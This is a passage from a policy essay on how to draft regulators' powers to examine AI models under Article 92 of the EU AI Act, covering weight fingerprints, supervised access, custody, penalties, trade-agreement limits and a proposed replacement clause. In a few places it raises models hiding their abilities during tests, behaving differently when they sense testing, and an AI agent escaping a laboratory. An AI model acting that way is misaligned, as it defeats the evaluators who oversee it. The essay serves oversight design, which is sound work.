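Checking that the version examined is the one the public uses should be easier with weights than it was with Huawei's code. A standard program can calculate a short fingerprint of a file, and the fingerprint changes if any number in the file changes. With access to the provider's servers, examiners could compare the fingerprint of the weights they received with that of the weights in use. They would not need to rebuild a frontier model from its training code and data, which is unrealistic because it would be extremely expensive and would almost certainly produce different weights.

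Companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint. The examiners would then need the rounded version as well, or would have to fall back on comparing the models' answers. They would be wise to check for a match on the first day, since Huawei's centre had been reading code for years before it learned that some was missing.

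## How such powers should be drafted

The wording of a statute affects how many skilled analysts an agency needs and how much they can achieve, although it cannot supply them. Most of the useful clauses already exist in laws on banks, online platforms, cartels or trade, so a drafter would mainly have to adapt them to AI models.

### Naming the question instead of the weights

An access request under Article 92 must state its purpose and reasons, and the implementing regulation also requires the Commission to specify the means of access and the components it wants. The Commission could meet both requirements by writing that it wanted the weights to investigate systemic risk. Nobody could tell from that what the examiners would do with the weights, or whether they had succeeded.

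A better clause would require the agency to state a question that an examination can answer. For example, the agency might ask whether a model gives usable help with making a nerve agent once its refusal training and filters are removed. Examiners can answer that by querying an unguarded version of the model, so they do not need the weights. If the agency asked whether the model hides its abilities during tests, examiners would have good reason to look at its internal states. The agency should also have to state what it would do with each likely answer, including a finding of nothing, because officials who do not know are probably not ready to ask.

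*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the researchers Rieke, Bogen and Robinson, who think code audits are most useful when there is "a clearly defined question" and a standard to measure the system against. It adds that people often learn little about an AI system from its code alone, because they can only assess the system in use.

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 offers a working precedent. It lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require a platform to demonstrate its algorithms in real time, or to run a test and show the results. The company does most of the technical work, but Ofcom needs enough expertise to choose the test and interpret what happens.

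Charnock and colleagues suggest how much access evaluators should have in different cases. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access might suit a model with a significant jump in ability. They would consider white-box access for a step change in ability, or when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation's result. These suggestions were written mainly for voluntary evaluations, but an agency could start from them and explain any departure.

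A clause focused on weights may also leave out better evidence. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards on statistical models, in fields from credit scoring to forensic DNA analysis, and 11 court rulings. Every field required some documentation, and most allowed requests or court orders for training data or code. None required developers to register their plans in advance, as drug companies do for clinical trials. Weights don't contain the test plan or the records of every run, so an agency that wants to know whether a provider reported its safety tests honestly should be able to demand both.

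Stating the question gives the provider a chance to prepare for it. The agency can limit this by disclosing the risk it is examining but keeping the test material secret. A more serious objection is that the agency cannot ask a precise question about a danger nobody has imagined. The clause should therefore allow exploratory questions, such as whether a model behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested. It should also let the agency widen an examination midway if it gives reasons based on what the examiners have found.

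### Supervised access that works

Supervised access should be the default, because it is cheaper for the agency and much less dangerous for the provider. Custody should require a specific reason, such as that the provider has interfered with an examination, that its systems cannot run the necessary test, or that it is likely to delete the model.

The European Commission already uses similar arrangements when companies need to see each other's secrets. Under its implementing regulation, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the Commission's full file on behalf of a provider facing a fine, and sometimes only on the Commission's premises. Any of them who goes to work for the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission. AI companies could reasonably ask the people who examine their models to accept the same conditions.

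Charnock and colleagues list further controls from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, escorts, staff screening and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices. They also list audit trails that record who connected to a server and what they did, which conflict with the Commission's power to have logging disabled. A drafter could resolve the conflict by having an independent third party keep a sealed log and open it only if there is a suspected leak or a dispute about what the examiners did. This would prevent the provider from watching the tests without requiring it to trust the examiners blindly.

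The main objection to supervised access is that a company controlling the machines could falsify the results. To help detect this, examiners can check the fingerprint of the weights and run a small model whose correct answers they already know. Wrong answers would mean that somebody has interfered with the system or that it does not work. A determined company might still get past both checks, so the law should also allow the weights to be taken into custody.

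Access also has to be usable. The European Commission's text of Article 92 requires providers to supply the access requested, but it does not oblige their engineers to explain anything. The implementing regulation bans constraints that impede an evaluation. It also treats an unusable file as never received, once the sender has had a chance to fix it. That rule would apply to a provider that sent weights in an unreadable format, but it covers information sent to the Commission, so it does little for examiners working on the provider's own systems.

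Under the Digital Services Act, inspectors can require a platform to explain its algorithms and can record the explanation. An AI law could likewise require a working version of the model, documentation, a contact person with authority over the relevant teams, and engineers who can answer questions. The examination period should begin only when a trial test runs correctly. Otherwise a provider could let login problems take up half of a four-week examination.

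This takes up the provider's staff time. Three engineers helping for 20 working days would lose 60 days of work between them, which a large provider can spare but a small one may not. Charnock and colleagues think that standard terms and a dedicated liaison would reduce the burden. Lawyers may also object that compelled explanations amount to self-incrimination. Since the *Orkem* judgment of 1989, the EU courts have let the Commission demand facts and documents in competition cases, but not an admission of guilt. A provider's engineers should therefore have to explain how a safeguard works, but not whether it satisfies the law.

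### Experts paid for by the company

British financial regulators rarely have enough specialists for every problem at every bank, so section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets them require a report from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The regulator either appoints the expert or approves the regulated firm's choice. In both cases, the regulated firm pays and must give the expert reasonable help. Section 104 of the Online Safety Act gives Ofcom a similar power over online platforms when it suspects a breach or wants to understand the risk of one.

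Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint outside experts but does not make the provider pay for them. Requiring providers to pay would help with one of the AI Office's worst problems, recruiting specialists. An outside firm can offer them far more than EU civil service pay, does not have to balance nationalities, and can put together a team for a single examination. The AI Office would need only a few people who can frame the question and judge the report.

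An expert who hopes for more work from the company has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects the accountants of listed companies. For compulsory examinations, the simplest protection is for the agency to choose the expert, sign the contract and send the company the bill.

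Company funding does not increase the number of experts, though. Many people who can examine a frontier model have worked for AI companies as employees or contractors, so strict independence rules could leave nobody to appoint. For the first few years, a workable rule might exclude anyone with recent ties to the company under examination and require full disclosure of ties to its competitors.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more permanent arrangement in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026). The legislation he outlined would place evaluators inside AI labs and introduce mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. The American nuclear regulator similarly stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant.

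Resident evaluators would have advantages that no access decision can match. They could see a model before its release and learn which engineers had raised doubts about a test. They would not have to wait for an exchange of letters to fail, and the weights would stay where they were. But two evaluators at each of fifteen providers would take 30 people, about three quarters of the AI Office's safety unit. Evaluators who work beside the engineers for years may also adopt the company's view, so they would need to rotate. And the American government, which for a time barred foreigners even from using Mythos, might not accept European officials inside Anthropic's offices.

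The two approaches work best together. Resident evaluators can find out which questions to ask, but a formal power is still necessary if the company refuses to let them investigate. Amodei's proposal deserves some suspicion because he heads a leading lab, and large companies can host evaluators more easily than their smaller rivals can. But it would also expose Anthropic to closer inspection than Article 92 has so far.

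### Keeping the model for later

An agency that cannot analyse a model this year may be able to do so in three years, if someone has kept it. Chou and colleagues recommend that companies keep dated versions of their models so that others can judge a disputed decision using the model that made it. Charnock and colleagues add that outside researchers need continued access to superseded models to repeat earlier tests. The Commission used a comparable power over documents in January 2025, when it ordered X, under the Digital Services Act, to preserve internal records about changes to its recommendation algorithm until the end of the year.

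The provider should store the model and send the agency only a fingerprint of the weights, commonly 64 characters long. The agency could use it to detect a substituted file later, and it would be worthless to a thief who broke into the agency's computers. The provider would also have to keep the code that runs the model, its filters and hidden instructions, and the records of its safety tests.

The duty to store model weights should cover major releases and any version involved in a serious incident, but not every weekly update. Storage is cheap, but the company must guard every copy, including copies of models it withdrew because they were dangerous.

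To reassure providers, the law should state that an ability discovered in a model with later methods is not in itself a breach. An examination could still prove that a provider had made a false statement or skipped a test that was available at the time.

### Refusal and delay

The most useful penalties for a weak agency are those it can impose without analysing anything. In 2006 European Commission inspectors sealed a room at the German energy company E.ON during a competition inspection and found the seal damaged the next morning. E.ON suggested, among other things, that a cleaning product might have affected it. The Commission fined the company €38 million in 2008 and did not have to prove that anybody had entered the room or removed a document. The EU courts upheld the fine.

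EU competition law also offers a model for the daily penalty that Article 92 lacks. It allows a penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day a company resists an inspection. At the maximum rate, the total would reach 3 percent of annual turnover, the Act's maximum fine, after 219 days (0.03 × 365 ÷ 0.05), and would then keep rising.

The EU has recently moved in this direction for AI products. According to *EU AI Act simplified*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office powers to carry out on-site and remote inspections and impose periodic penalties. These powers appear to cover AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot whose provider also built the underlying model, but not examinations of the model itself under Article 92. Extending them to models would close an odd gap.

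The law could also allow an adverse inference, which means treating a refusal as evidence against the company. EU anti-dumping law, which deals with unfairly cheap imports, lets the Commission decide a case on "the facts available" when a company withholds necessary information. Under a similar rule for AI, if a company refused a test for a dangerous ability, the Commission could assume that the model has that ability and require safeguards against it.

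How fair an adverse inference is depends on why providers refuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 providers are in breach and that 10 of those would refuse any examination. If the agency demands custody of the weights, 32 of the 80 compliant providers might also refuse because they fear theft, so only 10 of the 42 refusals (24 percent) would come from providers in breach. If the agency asks for supervised access instead, perhaps 4 compliant providers would refuse, and providers in breach would account for 10 of the 14 refusals (71 percent). This difference is why an adverse inference should follow only a refusal of supervised access. Even 71 percent leaves considerable doubt, so the inference should support protective measures and not a fine for the suspected breach.

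Last-resort conditions, such as those in Article 74(13) and in the compliance part of Article 92, protect trade secrets by making an agency try milder methods first. They also stop a weak agency that does not know what it needs from demanding everything. But they cause delay, which a company can prolong by answering each question almost completely. In early December, more than three months after its first formal requests, the AI Office was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. A provider may well have changed its model in that time.

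EU competition inspectors do not have to send questions before they arrive at a company's offices, so a last-resort condition is not legally required. A reasonable compromise would let the agency demand access if it is unlikely to get an answer from documents in time, or if the provider has not answered its question within 30 days. After a serious incident, the agency should be able to skip the waiting period. Companies would object that an agency could declare any documents inadequate, but it would have to state its question, so a court could check whether the documents were enough to answer it.

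### Money, publicity and leaks

The general EU budget funds enforcement of the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus now requires the AI Office to receive sufficient resources but doesn't specify an amount. Ofcom instead charges fees to large online companies, and the Commission charges the largest platforms a supervisory fee under the Digital Services Act.

The EU's fee has two flaws that an AI law should avoid. The Commission set out the calculation method in the wrong type of legal act, so in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions against Meta and TikTok. The court kept the fees in force for up to a year so the Commission could correct the mistake. The law also caps the fee at 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide net income, so a company that makes no profit pays nothing. AI companies can spend enormous sums on computing while reporting losses, so turnover or computing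 power would be a better basis for the fee. A fee makes the agency financially dependent on the industry, but this is less dangerous if legislators set the rate and no company can negotiate its own.

Another option is for the power to start only once somebody certifies that the agency can use it. The EU did this with its Entry/Exit System, a border database that could not begin operating until the Commission had declared a full test successful. Officials first expected it to start in 2020, and it began, in stages, in October 2025. A similar condition on access to AI models would make it easy for opponents to block the power by keeping the agency short of money. It makes more sense to require certification only for holding the weights. The agency could test models through an API and on the provider's premises from the start, but could take a copy of the weights only after independent security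 specialists had approved where it would store them.

Public reporting would show whether anyone uses the power and what they learn. American judges and prosecutors must report their wiretaps, and the federal courts publish yearly figures, including costs and the number of resulting arrests. An AI agency could publish the provider's name, the question, the depth and length of access, and a general answer. Brundage and colleagues suggest redacted reports for the public and full ones for company boards and, in some cases, regulators. They also suggest that each conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change.

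Publication can hurt a company that has done nothing wrong, because investors may treat any examination as bad news. The agency should therefore wait to publish until the examination ends, but for no more than perhaps six months, so that it cannot delay publication indefinitely by leaving an embarrassing case open. Reporting will also reveal when the agency does nothing, which is awkward for officials but gives legislators a much better basis for deciding on the next budget.

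If the agency's copy of a model leaks, the agency should pay for the damage. The EU treaties already make the EU liable for damage that its institutions cause. In 1973 Stanley Adams, an employee of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the European Commission documents about the company's illegal practices. The Commission's handling of the documents allowed Roche to identify Adams, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay for half of the damage, because Adams had been careless too.

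Anyone suing the EU normally has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of duty, which would be hard after a cyberattack that left few traces. A law could presume the agency at fault when a leak is shown to have come from its copy. A stolen frontier model might be worth more than many years of the AI Office's budget, so the liability would need a cap or insurance. The risk of liability might lead some officials to avoid taking custody of weights at all, which would be a good result in most cases, provided that they still used supervised access.

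### Trade agreements

A badly worded power to demand model weights could breach a trade agreement that bans demands for source code. These bans differ in ways that affect how the power should be drafted.

Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each member from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm "expressed in that source code", as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software from another member (*Digital Trade*, 2023). But a regulator or court may require a company to preserve its code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure. A footnote protects the code's status as a trade secret.

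An access decision that names one provider and states a question fits this exemption well, unlike a rule that every developer must hand over its code before release. Canada could argue that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which ties deployment to supplying requested code, makes access to a Canadian developer's code a condition for selling in the United States. The American government might answer that each evaluation is a specific examination, but that answer would be easier to defend if the bill required a reason for each request.

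The future of Article 19.16 is uncertain. On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to renew the USMCA in its current form, which triggered annual reviews until 2036, though the digital chapter remains binding. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), by the trade-compliance association ICPA, describes a public controversy that July over how the article affects AI oversight. It mentions a side letter on source code and model weights as one possible outcome, but ICPA had found no formal proposal by October.

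The EU's agreement with Britain is stricter. Article 207 bans demands for source code outright, not just as a condition of sale, and has no general exemption for investigations. It does have exceptions for courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting "public safety with regard to users online". The general and security exceptions also apply. According to a Euractiv report quoted in Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez*, EU trade officials cited this agreement when they asked for narrower source-code provisions in the AI Act.

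A British provider could therefore use Article 207 to resist an Article 92 demand for code. The Commission could plausibly invoke the exemption for public safety online if it were examining whether a chatbot helps users build bombs. That exemption would fit less well if the danger were an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory, and the Commission would probably have to rely on the general exceptions. Most of the leading American providers could not make the British provider's argument, because the EU has no comparable agreement with the United States.

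The Trans-Pacific agreement, or CPTPP, which Britain joined in 2024, bans members from demanding source code as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using software. Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* reproduces the ban, Article 14.17, which covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. Unlike the USMCA, the article has no exemption for investigations. A chatbot with millions of subscribers looks like mass-market software, but a model built for one power grid does not. A CPTPP member that wanted to inspect the chatbot's code would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions.

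A demand for weights alone may fall outside all three articles. But the Blavatnik School of Government's brief warns that nobody knows exactly how far such bans cover parts of an AI system such as training data, algorithms and APIs. Examiners also need code to run the weights. Supervised access reduces the problem, because the provider can run its own code while the examiners study the results and the model's internal states.

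The brief's preferred option for future treaties is to drop the source-code clauses and rely on trade-secret rules. If governments keep the clauses, it recommends a narrow definition of source code, explicit room for outside audits, and a broad exception modelled on the EU's for personal data. Negotiators can evidently obtain similar terms. Tech Policy Press notes that India's agreement with Britain explicitly preserved room for algorithmic accountability, while India's agreement with the EU did not.

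### Would a vaguer power frighten companies more?

All these conditions make the power less menacing, which may seem like a mistake if it works mainly as a threat. A provider that does not know what the Commission might demand has to prepare for the worst. Once the law lists the permitted grounds for custody, the provider's lawyers can work out how to avoid them. Schelling also described "the threat that leaves something to chance", which is frightening because nobody fully controls the danger.

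This argument is strongest before anyone has tested the power, when companies can only guess how the agency will behave. But an access decision requires deliberate steps by officials, who have to sign it, find examiners and defend it in court. Vague wording makes it harder to defend. The bargaining model can include the courts by splitting the chance of follow-through into the chance that the agency issues a decision and the chance that the decision survives a legal challenge.

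Suppose a broad demand for custody would cost a provider €100 million, and the agency would issue it in 20 percent of cases, with 60 percent of those demands surviving. The provider should then concede up to €12 million to avoid it. A narrow demand for supervised access might cost €28 million, but the agency might issue it in 70 percent of cases, with 90 percent of those demands surviving. Avoiding it would be worth a concession of up to €17.6 million. The broad demand would be worth a larger concession only if the agency were willing to issue it in more than 29 percent of cases.

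The disagreement is therefore about how willing the agency is to act. An agency with plenty of staff, secure premises and political support could make good use of a broad power. The AI Office is not in that position, and its broad power has not visibly deterred anyone so far. The CFTC's experience with trading firms also suggests that a sweeping demand can unite an industry against it before officials inspect any code. A narrow power with custody in reserve keeps some of the broad power's threat and is one the agency can realistically use soon.

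### Rewriting Article 92(3)

Article 92(3) lets the Commission request access to a model through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The only limit in the clause is the word "appropriate", though the implementing regulation adds some others. A replacement might read as follows.

> 1. The Commission may, by decision, require a provider to open a model to examination to answer a stated question about compliance or systemic risk.
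>
> 2. The decision shall state the question, the method, the least access the method requires, and the action each likely answer would support. The Commission may keep test material secret.
>
> 3. Access may include weights, internal states, code, and training and test records. Examiners shall work on the provider's systems. The Commission may take a copy of the weights only if the provider has obstructed an examination, cannot run the method, or is likely to destroy the model. Independent specialists must first certify the place of storage.
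>
> 4. The provider shall supply a working model, proof that it matches the version in use, documentation, and staff who can explain it. The examination period begins when a trial test succeeds.
>
> 5. The provider shall preserve the model and its test records for five years from the decision.
>
> 6. The Commission may issue a decision if the provider has not answered the question within 30 days of a request, or if documents are unlikely to answer it in time. After a serious incident it may issue one immediately.
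>
> 7. If a provider refuses supervised access, the Commission may impose daily penalties. It may also presume the answer least favourable to the provider, but only for protective measures.
>
> 8. The Commission shall publish the question and a summary of the answer within six months of the decision. It shall compensate the provider for any leak from a copy it holds.

| Change | Why it helps a weak agency | Main function |
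|---|---|---|
| A stated question and method | The agency demands only what it can analyse, and can defend the demand in court | Lever |
| Supervised access by default | The threat becomes cheap enough to carry out | Lever |
| Custody on listed grounds, in certified premises | Obstruction leads to something the provider fears more | Lever |
| A working model and staff to explain it | Examiners spend their time on tests and find more breaches | Deterrent |
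| Five years of preservation | Better methods can expose a false statement later | Deterrent |
| A 30-day limit on the exchange of documents | The agency can examine more providers each year | Deterrent |
| Daily penalties and a presumption after refusal | The agency can act without a technical finding | Deterrent and lever |
| Publication of each use | Voters and companies can see real examinations, and the agency's reputation depends on them | Signal and lever |
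| Compensation for leaks | Providers have less reason to refuse, and officials have more reason to leave the weights where they are | Lever |

The clause names weights explicitly, which would end the argument about whether "source code" covers them. It leaves out fees and company-paid experts, which belong in the Act's articles on funding and on appointing experts.

Most of these changes would need new legislation, since an implementing regulation cannot create a presumption or a daily penalty that the Act does not provide for. But the Commission could apply the paragraph on the question and method now. It already has to state the purpose, means and conditions of every access decision, and it is free to add the question it wants to answer and what it would do with the result.
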